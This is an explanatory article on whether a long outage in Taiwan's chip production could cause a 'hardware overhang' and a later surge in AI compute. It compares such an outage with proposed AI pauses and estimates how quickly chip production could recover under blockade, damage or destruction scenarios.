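# Hardware overhang and the rebound in AI compute after a Taiwan chip outage

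## What is a hardware overhang, and how could a chip outage create one?

A hardware overhang is a state in which artificial intelligence (AI) could improve quickly because hardware and software have advanced unevenly and one can suddenly make use of the other. Writers on the future of AI have used the term since at least 2010, at first for a surplus of computers that programs were not yet good enough to exploit. A long outage in Taiwan's chip production could create the opposite imbalance. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips. If they delivered almost none for a year or more, researchers could keep improving algorithms and engineers could keep designing chips while the world's supply of computing power stopped growing. Once the factories reopened, computing power might catch up quickly, and AI might advance faster for a while than it did before the outage.

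Almost nobody has modelled a hardware overhang caused by a chip outage. The nearest published work covers deliberate pauses, in which companies or governments stop training more capable AI while chip production may continue, and slower growth in computing power, as in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). In an outage, by contrast, Taiwan's chip factories would deliver no, or almost no, new AI chips for a period. A war, a blockade, a cyber-attack or a long power grid failure could cause one. China could also have a motive to cause one deliberately. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, raises the possibility that Chinese leaders would look for ways to slow the United States down if they believed it was close to an AI breakthrough.

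### Chips, foundries and the compute stock

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) defines "compute", or computing power, as specialised chips plus the data centres and electricity that run them. An AI developer, or "lab", divides its compute among serving customers, research that makes models more capable and research that makes them safer, and these uses compete for the same chips.

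AI chips are processors that carry out many simple arithmetic operations in parallel. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Neither company makes its own chips. According to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*, American companies concentrate on design, and Taiwanese foundries produce the chips and sell them back. A foundry makes chips to other companies' designs, and the most important one for AI is the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). The designer releases a finished design to the foundry, a step known as tape-out. The foundry etches the circuits onto silicon wafers, and a further process, advanced packaging, joins the processor to its memory. The chip then goes into a server, and the server into a data centre. An outage in Taiwan would interrupt the steps between the design office and the data centre.

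The compute stock is the total computing power of the AI chips installed and working at a given time. The production rate is the computing power of the new chips made in a given period. An outage cuts the production rate to zero or nearly zero. The stock stays roughly the same because AI chips generally last several years, though people in the industry dispute how many.

The research group Epoch AI tracks both quantities. Because chips differ greatly in speed, its *AI Chip Sales* database converts them into equivalents of the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The conversion is based on each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations. Google's TPUv7 has a peak rate about 2.3 times that of an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Real performance can differ from these specifications. The database also counts chips when they are delivered, which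 may be some time before a data centre switches them on.

In January 2026 Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put total AI compute at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The stock tripled during 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, so if deliveries had stopped at the start of that year, the world would have ended it with about a third of the compute it actually had. Growth has stayed fast since then. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, puts the increase in computing capacity over a year at 2.6-fold.

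The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing too, by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026). Epoch AI attributes the growth partly to rising manufacturing volumes and partly to new generations of chips, each much more powerful than the last. In an outage, manufacturing volume would collapse at once, but the engineers designing the next generation could carry on because they do not work in the factories.

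### Effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a model needs to learn from data. Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run known at the time, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Labs also need experimental compute, the computing power researchers use to test new algorithms before committing to a final training run.

Developers can improve a model by using more operations or by getting more out of each one. Algorithmic efficiency measures the latter, and it doubles when the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves. A classic yardstick is AlexNet, a program that set a record for recognising images in 2012. The compute needed to match its performance has since fallen about threefold a year, according to *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026). The report also cites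 a newer estimate of about sixfold a year for modern AI models. Most of the gain comes from many small changes, and only a little from rare breakthroughs.

Multiplying the two quantities gives effective compute:

E = A × C

Here C is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency relative to a starting date, and E is the compute a developer would have needed at that date to get the same result. Better algorithms thus have the same effect as more chips.

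Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth in effective compute by multiplying three yearly factors. Compute per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, spending on chips about 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten, or one order of magnitude a year. An outage would keep better chips from reaching data centres, and extra money could not buy chips that had not been made, but algorithms might still become about three times as efficient each year.

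Suppose a lab's largest training run uses 10²⁶ operations, training compute normally grows fourfold a year, and algorithms improve threefold a year regardless of chip supply. Suppose also that an outage now lasts exactly one year, and that when it ends the lab immediately gets all the compute it would have had without the outage.

| Moment | A | C (operations) | E = A × C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the outage | 1 | 1 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁶ |
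| End of the outage | 3 | 1 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| After full recovery | 3 | 4 × 10²⁶ | 12 × 10²⁶ |

Effective compute grows threefold over the year of the outage, instead of the usual twelvefold, and then fourfold in one step when the new chips arrive. That last step comes entirely from hardware, because the lab was already running its better algorithms on its old chips and E already included their benefit. The exception would be a scale-dependent improvement, an algorithmic change whose benefit grows with the amount of training compute. A lab that found one during the outage would get little from it until the new chips came, and A would then rise together with C.

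### The senses of "overhang"

In its older sense, the term belongs to a debate about whether hardware or software would be the last obstacle to human-level AI. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, summarised an argument that he and Carl Shulman had presented at a conference. If hardware is the last obstacle, developers will build the first human-level system as soon as the biggest computer they can afford is able to run it. They will have little computing power left for more copies, and further progress can go no faster than the supply of hardware grows. If software is the last obstacle, computers will become far more powerful than a human-level AI needs before anyone knows how to write one. Once someone does, the owners of that hardware can immediately run many copies, or faster or larger versions. Sandberg thought that a rapid and sharp "intelligence explosion", a runaway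 process in which AI improves AI, could then follow, and that the change would be sharper the later the software arrived.

In a passage that appears in *Future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011), Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn similarly predicted that the first AI would run on a computer several orders of magnitude faster than human-level intelligence requires. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang*, a reference page from a group that studies the future of AI, defines the term as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when the software for them arrives. It also describes the opposite case, in which the software arrives while hardware is still expensive, and powerful AI stays rare for a time because each system costs so much to run. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* emphasizes new algorithms that use existing computers far more efficiently than the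 old ones did.

Usage of the term has since drifted. The short post *Taboo "compute overhang"* complains that it has no agreed definition. When its author asked friends what it meant, the most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post calls this definition useless because very little hardware would be enough with arbitrarily good algorithms, so the statement means nothing until one specifies the algorithms. It recommends defining the term at every use, and prefers the definition that an overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs.

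AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* uses a similar definition. An overhang exists to the extent that leading labs could quickly increase the capabilities of their systems "if they wanted to and were allowed to", especially by using more training compute. It can therefore be measured in orders of magnitude of training compute. The definition includes "allowed to" because it was written for a dispute over whether legal limits on AI training would only delay progress, which would then come in a burst.

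A Taiwan outage would reverse Sandberg's account, in which hardware accumulates while software is stuck. Chip production would stall while knowledge accumulated, in the form of better training methods and finished chip designs that no factory was making. Under the definition in *Cruxes for overhang*, labs would have almost no overhang during the outage, because nobody could sell them more chips, even though they wanted more compute and no rule forbade it. The overhang would open only when manufacturing resumed, and its size would depend on how much training compute the labs could then add, and how soon.

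### The argument in seven premises

A rebound is a period after manufacturing returns in which compute grows faster than it did before the outage. The argument for expecting a dangerous one is as follows.

1. New chips stop. Taiwan's foundries deliver no, or almost no, AI chips, other countries cannot fill the gap, and the compute stock stops growing.
2. Algorithms keep improving. Researchers go on raising algorithmic efficiency with the chips they already have.
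3. Chip designs keep improving. Companies such as Nvidia and Google go on developing new generations, so that the first chips made after the outage are considerably better than the last ones made before it.
4. Manufacturing returns quickly. Factories in Taiwan or elsewhere get back to high volume in a short time.
5. Compute regains its trend path, the course it would have followed had there been no outage.
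6. Effective compute therefore jumps. Growth that would have taken the whole length of the outage arrives in a much shorter period, on top of the algorithmic gains made in the meantime.
7. The jump speeds takeoff and cancels safety time. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI moves from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. If the jump shortens that passage, society loses at the most dangerous stage the time for safety work that the outage had seemed to provide.

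Each premise can fail separately, with different results. If the factories reopened quickly but production only resumed its old growth rate from the level at which it had stopped, compute would remain behind its trend path by the length of the outage. If compute did return to its trend path but researchers, short of chips for experiments, had found few new algorithms in the meantime, effective compute would still rise steeply, but to a lower level than it would have reached without an outage.

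The last premise depends on when the jump in compute comes and how much the lost time matters. Takeoff would go faster only if the new compute arrived when AI systems were near or past human-level research ability. A jump years earlier might not affect its speed. Even a faster takeoff would cancel out the extra time for safety research only if the months lost during takeoff were worth at least as much to safety researchers as the months gained during the outage.

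## Does the overhang argument against AI pauses apply to a chip outage?

The worry that AI progress would surge after a stoppage comes from the debate over deliberate pauses. Opponents argue that pausing AI for some years would make the eventual advance faster and more dangerous. Supporters reply that the benefits of the delay outweigh the harm from the surge. Most such pauses would leave chip factories intact, so only part of the argument applies to an outage in Taiwan.

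### The case that a pause makes later progress more dangerous

The overhang argument became prominent in 2023, when campaigners called for a halt to training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Most of their proposals restricted training but not hardware research, partly because gamers and scientists use the same graphics processors and few governments would want to stop them from improving. Opponents argued that hardware would therefore keep improving during a pause, and that if the pause ended all at once, developers could put the whole improvement into training immediately. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a dollar could buy doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty years.

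Lifting the pause in stages would only partly help. The hardware developers could legally use would still have to catch up, so it would improve faster during the phase-out than it would have without any pause. Opponents also doubt that governments would keep to a careful schedule.

They fear a jump more than the same progress spread over years because of alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend. If each generation of models is only slightly more capable than the last, researchers can find and correct its faults and use well-tested older models to help supervise the new one. A jump skips those intermediate generations. A pause would also confine safety researchers to models no stronger than the ones that existed when it began. On this view, society gains time while safety research is least productive but has less of it later, when that research could achieve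 the most.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) lists the overhang among fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. In his scenario, hardware and algorithms keep improving while AI development stands still, and ending the pause leads to "explosive advances" that are riskier than steady progress would have been. The world would also have had no chance to get used to weaker systems. At the extreme, the pause might last until superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could run on consumer hardware, which no government could control. Bostrom does not estimate the size or likelihood of the overhang. The paper's models of timing, which weigh gains in safety against the deaths that earlier superintelligence might prevent, also leave it out. In many of those models, the best policy is to reach human-level AI quickly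 and then pause for a few months or years, because researchers learn fastest once they have the real system to study.

The most detailed version of the worry comes from people who want a slowdown. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, called for a verified agreement between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Under this proposal, "Plan A", countries would keep building data centres while the agreement restrained progress in algorithms. Its later post, *How to pace the US frontier*, warns that an international agreement can leave "dry tinder", such as large amounts of compute that nobody is using to make AI more capable. If the agreement dissolved, that compute could drive a very fast takeoff. According to the post, the problem is less serious for US-only rules, since China would catch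 up in about a year and the rules could not last much longer than that.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors, gave an example in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Suppose that in 2029 the two countries are a year away from superintelligence and agree to stop. If the deal collapses in 2033, they resume the race with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much compute, and may be only a month away.

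Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates larger figures from the plan's own assumptions, under which the world's compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, the explosion would therefore be 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast as one in 2030, and if it collapsed in 2040, about 600 times as fast. A process that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks or less than a day, respectively. An overhang would also build up in software, because companies could keep inventing algorithms that the agreement forbade them to use.

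How much harm this does depends on what would have happened without the agreement. Forethought notes that if an intelligence explosion was already 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one could hardly be worse. But a shortage of compute might otherwise have prevented any explosion, in which case the accumulated chips would create a new danger.

Plan A acknowledges the problem and proposes that each side be able to destroy the other's new data centres if the deal fails. The United States might build its new centres in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada, because attacks there would be less likely to start a world war. This is meant to return both countries to roughly the compute they had before the agreement. After a chip outage, both countries would start from about that level anyway.

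### The case that the delay matters more

*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an August 2023 post, argues that opponents of a pause let a second-order effect outweigh a first-order one. The direct effect of a pause is delay, and the rebound is a consequence of that delay. A second-order effect can sometimes be larger than the first-order one, but the post puts the burden of proof on those who think so.

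To prove that a pause does net harm, its opponents must show that most progress in alignment will come from studying models close to superhuman ability. They must also show that the rebound would be so fast that, by the time AI reaches a given level, safety researchers would have achieved less than they would have without the pause. The post accepts the first claim for the sake of argument but disputes that the rebound would be that fast.

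The post compares two paths for AI capabilities. They could rise from 0 to 10 in ten equal steps, or stay at 0 for nine periods and gain all ten points in the tenth. The steady path gives researchers more time with capable models. That helps only if danger begins at 10 rather than at 7 or 2, and only if lessons from the weaker models still apply to the dangerous ones. The argument also depends on labs gaining all ten points in the last period, after a pause, which is unlikely according to the post.

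The post's reason is that progress needs chips, algorithms, and supporting infrastructure, including software tools and skilled teams. A pause would reduce demand for nearly all of these inputs. Companies would invest less in chip research and factories, and fewer people would enter the field. Some of the missing work also has to happen in sequence, so extra money after the pause could not speed it up much. The post cites the chip shortage of 2023 as strong evidence that a pause would not clear every bottleneck at once.

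The claim about falling demand for chips is weaker than it was in 2023. AI companies now earn large revenues from existing models, and customers would still want more of them even if a rule barred companies from training better ones. One proposal in *How to pace the US frontier* would require companies to devote at least 70% of their compute to outside customers, which would give them a commercial reason to keep buying chips.

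The reply also depends on timing. Suppose AI would normally take two years to go from near-human to far superhuman ability. If labs needed at least two years to use up the overhang, safety researchers would lose none of their time with advanced models. They would lose a great deal of it only if labs could use up the overhang in a few months.

AI Impacts adds that a limit on training produces a burst only if it ends suddenly or labs find a way round it, and if labs can then largely catch up with where they would have been. A limit that is permanent or rises gradually need not produce a burst. But a sudden end is plausible, because a law could expire, a court could strike it down, or a foreign breakthrough could frighten a government into repealing it.

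Even after a sudden repeal of the pause, lost experience would slow the labs down. A training run of 10²⁸ operations would go better if the lab had completed one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. Better models also bring in revenue, attract investors and researchers, and speed up research, which leads to further progress. A pause interrupts this cycle, so AI Impacts expects labs to make up some of the lost progress, but not all of it.

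### Three kinds of stoppage

The arguments on both sides depend on what a stoppage leaves unused, which varies with what is stopped. A halt to large training runs bars labs from training models above a certain size. A cap on hardware limits how many AI chips companies may make or install.

| | Halt to large training runs | Cap on hardware | Chip outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do chips accumulate? | Yes, if companies keep buying them for customers | Only up to the cap | No; the stock stays about level |
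| Does training continue? | Only below the limit | Yes, on the permitted chips | Yes, on the chips already installed |
| Do algorithms advance? | Yes, unless the halt also covers research; labs cannot test them at full scale | Yes, but experimental compute is scarce | Yes, but experimental compute is scarce |
| What is left unused at the end? | Chips that labs can switch to training at once; algorithms untested at large scale | Spare factory capacity; better chip designs; scale-dependent improvements | Better chip designs; unspent money; perhaps empty data centres; scale-dependent improvements |

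Some proposals for a halt go further than the table's first case. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would restrict both the scale of training and dangerous AI research, so fewer new algorithms would have accumulated by the time the restrictions ended.

Most chips that accumulate during a training halt would be running models for customers, and a lab could move them to training soon after the halt ended. In an outage, a lab can divert chips from customers or combine several smaller clusters from the start, so its largest training run may keep growing for a while even though the world's stock of chips does not. By the end of the outage, the lab will have used up much of the slack that a training halt would have preserved.

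If the compute stock kept growing at Epoch AI's figure of 2.6-fold a year through a two-year training halt, it would be almost seven times as large when the halt ended, and all of it would already be in data centres. After a two-year chip outage, the stock would be about the same size as at the start. Even if the factories reopened at their old output and growth rate, they would need roughly two more years to bring the stock to the size it would have reached by the end of a training halt. Better chip designs or additional factories could shorten that time.

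A chip outage resembles a cap on hardware more than a halt to training. Forethought leans towards starting with such a cap, which would ban the construction of new data centres and chip factories but let capabilities rise slowly through software. This would leave a much smaller overhang. It would also be easy to reverse, because a government could later allow more chips, whereas one that had let chips accumulate would have to destroy them to change course.

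Forethought also sees two drawbacks. Developers short of compute may use smaller models whose internal reasoning people cannot follow, instead of large models that reason in readable text. New algorithms also reach secret projects more easily than chips do. An outage would likewise push labs toward smaller models and new algorithms, without any agreement to keep software progress slow.

A similar idea came up in the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A. One participant proposed heavily restricting the supply of compute while letting algorithms advance, and thought that in many cases this alone could gain 15 to 30 years. Another pointed out that an unexpected breakthrough in algorithms would have a much greater effect if chips were abundant than if their supply had been restricted. Both points favour scarce hardware for as long as the scarcity lasts. The scarcity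 caused by an outage would last until the factories recovered, and a breakthrough made shortly before then would soon have new chips to run on.

An outage would also give companies and governments strong reasons to build chip factories outside Taiwan, because chips would be scarce and expensive while demand stayed high. Nobody has much reason to build factories under a lasting cap. Once Taiwan recovered from an outage, the world might have more capacity to make AI chips than before.

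### What carries over to an outage

Forethought's figure of an intelligence explosion 25 times as fast does not apply to a chip outage. That figure depends on a hundred times as much compute already being installed when the agreement fails, and almost none is added during an outage. An outage also cannot end as suddenly as a legal limit. A government can repeal a law in a day, but a factory needs time to restart, and its chips must then be packaged and installed in data centres.

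The objection that a pause deprives safety researchers of good models also mostly doesn't apply to an outage. Labs would still be free to train better models on the chips they have, and safety researchers could study those models. The researchers might have trouble getting enough compute, since they would compete for it with paying customers and with colleagues working on capabilities.

The end of a chip outage would bring down the cost of compute, and AI Impacts acknowledges that a rapid fall in that cost could let labs scale up their training quickly. It sets this possibility aside because it has nothing to do with labs pausing. The same post lists an increase in the cost of compute among the scenarios to which overhang "clearly doesn't apply". This appears to rule out the overhang worry for an outage, which makes compute more expensive, but the remark fits a lasting increase rather than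 one that reverses when the outage ends.

In a chip outage, supporters of a pause lose one of their best replies to the overhang argument. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* predicts a slow recovery after a pause because a pause holds back every input together. It concedes that a sharp spike afterwards would be much less surprising if only one input stopped, "i.e. hardware production", and the rest continued at the same speed. An outage comes close to that case, since investors would still want better AI, chip designers would still have work, and labs would still be selling their existing models. But the paper adds that much depends on which input stops. Researchers need chips to test algorithms, so the other inputs may not continue at the same speed during an outage.

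A chip outage would have the same benefit of delay as a pause, since it would postpone any dangerous AI that would otherwise have arrived during it. Fast progress as models approach superhuman ability is also a concern in both cases, because safety researchers may learn more from a month with nearly superhuman models than from a month years earlier. AI Impacts' point about lost experience also applies, because labs with a fixed stock of chips could not do the intermediate training runs that would have prepared them for much larger ones.

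The full argument about accumulated chips would apply if a war over Taiwan ended the agreement between the United States and China after several years of Plan A. Kokotajlo mentions such a war as one way the agreement could break down. The war would cut off new chips and end the restraint on using the old ones at the same time. Unless the two sides destroyed the data centres they had built since the agreement, they could begin racing with years of accumulated compute before any factory reopened.

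## What would an outage stop, and how fast could production return?

An outage would stop almost all of the world's production of advanced AI chips. Nearly every such chip passes through TSMC, and most of TSMC's factories, or fabs, are in Taiwan. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all rely on TSMC for their chips. The main exception is Huawei, whose chips made up about 6% of the AI chips shipped in 2025. US export controls cut Huawei off from TSMC, so it uses a separate manufacturing chain that a Taiwan outage would leave largely unaffected.

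How fast production could return depends on what caused the outage. If a blockade ended with the fabs unharmed, production might return to roughly its old rate within a year. If a war destroyed the fabs and scattered their engineers, the world would have to build new fabs elsewhere, which would take at least three to five years.

### What other countries could still make

In Nvidia's H100, six fast memory chips surround the processor die, according to IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made*. The dies come from leading-edge wafers, which the industry labels "3 nanometre", "5 nanometre" and so on. TSMC makes about 90% of these wafers. The high-bandwidth memory comes mostly from the Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron. They ship it to TSMC for packaging, usually by TSMC's own method, CoWoS.

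Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its advanced wafers. Most of the remaining wafers went into phones, computers and other products.

The world made 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced wafers for 2025's chips, so the AI designers used roughly 400,000. TSMC's competitors, chiefly Samsung and Intel, made about a tenth of the total, or some 330,000. By wafer count alone, they could have supplied most of 2025's AI chips if they had dropped all their other customers. They would fall further short now. If the total computing power of new AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year and each chip becomes about 1.6 times as powerful, the number of chips must also grow about 1.6-fold. AI would then need nearly a fifth of 2025's wafer supply.

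A wafer count also leaves out the work of moving a design from one foundry to another. Engineers adapt each chip to the process of the foundry that will make it, and getting a chip to work on a new process takes years, according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*. It can be done with enough notice, and Samsung made a generation of Nvidia's gaming chips a few years ago. But a designer who had prepared only for TSMC would have nothing ready to send to Samsung or Intel when an outage began. Older fabs could help a little, but training a model on older types of chip might cost up to 10 or 20 times as much, Yadav and Reason estimate in a Bristol AI Safety Centre report on how Taiwan might protect its chip industry.

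TSMC's Arizona fabs avoid the problem of moving designs, but Stratechery notes that they make only a portion of TSMC's chips and send those back to Taiwan for packaging and testing. In an outage, Arizona would keep producing wafers, but nobody could make them into AI chips until they could be packaged elsewhere.

Packaging might be the easiest gap to fill. According to industry estimates that Epoch AI uses, CoWoS capacity grew nearly fivefold, from about 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. No company has expanded leading-edge wafer production anywhere near that fast. But TSMC expanded packaging with its own engineers and nearby suppliers, and a packaging plant in Arizona or Korea would have neither during an outage.

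Much of the rest of the supply chain is in Taiwan too. Nvidia's newest platform, Vera Rubin, relies on 150 Taiwanese partners, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*. AMD's rival system depends on Taiwanese companies that package chips and assemble servers. Micron also makes some of its memory in Taiwan, where an earthquake in December 2020 shut two of its fabs, Tom's Hardware reported. Fabs in Korea and the United States buy materials from Taiwanese suppliers and might need years to find substitutes.

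Specialists are also hard to replace. TSMC has said that it will not move its research or its most advanced production out of Taiwan, according to an older Council on Foreign Relations article. When a fab in Arizona has a problem that its own staff cannot solve, the specialists who can are usually in Taiwan.

Donald Trump expects the United States to account for half of chip manufacturing by 2029. The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that American fabs will help soon enough to make a meaningful difference in the competition with China, partly because of labour and water shortages. For at least the next few years, an outage in Taiwan would leave everyone outside China with almost no new AI chips.

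### What a year without new chips would cost

The combined computing power of new AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year, doubling about every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since then, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips reach customers in volume. Output can still rise quickly. Google's partner Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Because the newer chips were also more powerful, the combined computing power of the shipments doubled.

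If output grows 2.5-fold every year, each year's production is 1.5 times as large as all earlier production combined. Most of the compute in existence is therefore new, and losing a single year of production would greatly reduce the total.

The existing stock would also shrink, because chips wear out and nobody could replace them. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI might affect the economy, assumes that the compute stock shrinks by 30% a year. At that rate, compounded continuously, 100 units of compute would become about 74 after one year and 55 after two. *GATE* bases the rate on Titan, an American supercomputer whose 18,688 graphics processors lasted 2.8 years on average before failing.

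The real loss would probably be smaller. Some of Titan's processors failed unusually early, and their replacements lasted much longer. The compute stock is also young, since it tripled in 2025. Owners normally retire working chips when better ones make them uneconomic to run. In an outage no better ones would arrive, and even an old chip would be worth the electricity.

Besides diverting chips from their own customers, the leading labs could get them from other companies. Epoch AI points out that the labs use only part of the world's AI compute and have been increasing their compute faster than the total by taking a larger share of it. An outage would make that compute more expensive, but a lab with enough money could keep renting or buying chips from companies that get less value from them.

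### A blockade or power failure that leaves the fabs intact

In the mildest kind of outage, the fabs would be undamaged but would lack electricity, chemicals, memory from Korea, or a way to get finished chips off the island. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, so a blockade could cut off several of these at once. Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel, has warned that a disruption of the island's energy supply could devastate the world economy. Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026) reported that Taiwan's economics ministry dismissed the warning.

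The more completely the fabs had shut down, the harder they would be to restart. With a little power and a small staff, TSMC could keep its clean rooms clean and its machines in working order. Without that power and staff, the equipment would deteriorate. Lithography machines, which print the circuits onto the wafer, need constant maintenance, and Yadav and Reason think they might not work properly for even a day without someone managing them.

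After a complete shutdown, a fab would first need steady power and fresh gases and chemicals. Engineers would then have to clean the building and requalify each machine, which means bringing it back within its tolerances and running test wafers through it. They could start making chips for customers only after these steps. They would probably scrap the wafers that were half-finished when the shutdown began.

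After production restarted, the first finished chips would take months to ship. Chipmaking involves more than a thousand steps, as Malay Mail (2021) reported, and a leading-edge wafer typically spends about a hundred days in the fab. Epoch AI places fabrication of the processor die roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and packaging roughly eight weeks before. The wait would be about four months if the 16 weeks include the wafer's time in the fab, or about seven months if they begin when the wafer is finished.

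The first deliveries might also be small, because yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, could be low after a long stoppage. Engineers often can't tell whether they have fixed a fault until the next wafers come out. If requalification took one to four months, deliveries might approach their old rate between five months and a year after the blockade ended.

That range is a rough calculation, because nobody has restarted a whole country's leading-edge fabs after they sat idle for a year. The known cases are much smaller. An earthquake in southern Taiwan in February 2016 delayed some of TSMC's deliveries by up to about 50 days, and a winter storm in February 2021 stopped a Samsung fab in Texas. In both cases the rest of the industry kept running, and the company could call in its suppliers' engineers. After a blockade, every fab in Taiwan would need those engineers at the same time.

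Production would rebound most suddenly from an outage if the fabs had kept running behind a blockade. With enough energy and chemicals, TSMC could keep making processor dies and store them until shipping resumed. Memory makers in Korea could also build up stocks, if they expected the blockade to end soon and did not switch their lines to memory for phones and computers. Once the blockade ended, the stored dies would need only packaging, so the first chips could ship about two months later. Packaging capacity would limit how fast the rest followed.

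A blockade would also discourage companies from building fabs elsewhere. A foundry incurs nearly all its costs before it sells anything, so a fab without customers is ruinous. According to Stratechery, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said he was "very nervous" about investing $52–56 billion in 2026, even though customers were asking for more chips than TSMC could make. A competitor that started building during a blockade would need two or three years to finish, and Taiwan's fabs might reopen at any time, so few would take that risk without a government guarantee.

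### Damaged fabs

A war, a large earthquake or sabotage could leave the buildings standing but ruin some of the equipment. Yadav and Reason think that if China invaded, Taiwan would be more likely to quietly disable key equipment than to blow up its fabs. Demolition would wreck the island's economy and probably would not deter China, whose claim to Taiwan has little to do with chips. Sabotage would deny China the fabs with less political damage. It could also turn a short outage into a long one, even if no missile hit a fab.

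Even limited damage can stop a production line, because every wafer has to pass through every step. Repairs would have to wait for the last replacement part to arrive, which would probably be a lithography machine. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Buyers commonly wait a year or more for one, and the wait could grow if several fabs needed machines at once. Chipmaking equipment was already scarce in June 2026, when Wei told reporters that TSMC could not get enough of it and that equipment makers were short of components (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*).

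TSMC's main fabs in Taiwan are in Hsinchu, Taichung and Tainan, and one earthquake is unlikely to cripple them all. Engineers could move undamaged machines from several fabs into one and get a complete line working before replacements for the damaged machines arrived.

TSMC would probably restore production of AI chips first. Phone and computer makers would object, but AI companies could outbid them, and the American government would have military reasons to side with the AI companies. If AI chips need about a fifth of the world's advanced wafers and Taiwan normally makes most of the rest as well, TSMC could return to its earlier output of AI chips with perhaps a quarter of its capacity working. The supply of AI chips could therefore recover well before the chip industry as a whole, perhaps in one to three years depending on the damage.

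### Destroyed fabs and dispersed staff

In the worst case, Taiwan would lose both its fabs and the people who know how to run them. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a LessWrong post, predicts that one side or the other would probably destroy much of Taiwan's chip industry if fighting began. The war could spread to other countries' fabs. If China disabled American fabs through cyber-attacks, the United States would probably retaliate against China's, and hardly anyone might be left making advanced chips.

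Recovery would then depend on new fabs abroad. GATE draws on a survey of 635 fab projects between 1990 and 2020. These took 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, depending on the region. Wei says a new TSMC fab takes two to three years, and expects TSMC's 2026 spending to add significant supply only in 2028 and 2029. A new fab also needs time to raise its yield and reach full volume, so three to five years is a reasonable estimate for a single project that goes well.

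Rebuilding a whole industry at once would be slower than completing a single project. Yadav and Reason report that TSMC owns about half of the machines ASML has sold. To replace them, ASML would have to repeat a large part of its past production while its other customers were also trying to expand. Makers of other tools, builders of clean rooms, and suppliers of very pure chemicals would face the same problem.

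Staff might be even scarcer. Part of TSMC's advantage is its engineers' unwritten knowledge, such as which small adjustment will fix a process that is producing too many faulty chips. If the engineers escaped, they could teach others in Arizona or Japan, and a rebuilt TSMC might be running in a few years. Yadav and Reason doubt that an evacuation would work. The organisers would have to identify the irreplaceable people in advance, get them out during an invasion and persuade them to go back to work. Without TSMC's engineers, Samsung and Intel would have to rely on their own methods, which have so far produced worse results.

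Chip designers could meanwhile adapt their products to Samsung's and Intel's processes. That would take years, but the fabs would too, so the redesigns need not add to the delay.

### Why published estimates run from 20 months to 15 years

The LessWrong post gives two estimates of the recovery. According to a report that the post links to but does not name, other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. According to a 2022 discussion among chip specialists, world production of microprocessors would fall to "early 2000s levels for perhaps 15 years".

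| Estimate | What it measures | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| 20 months | Time for other firms to catch up with TSMC | Not stated in the post |
| 1.6–2.2 years | Fab construction, from the start of building to production | Normal supplies of tools, materials and staff |
| 2–3 years | Construction of a new TSMC fab | TSMC's own engineers and suppliers |
| 15 years | Time that world chip production would stay depressed | Loss of Taiwan's fabs, suppliers and engineers |

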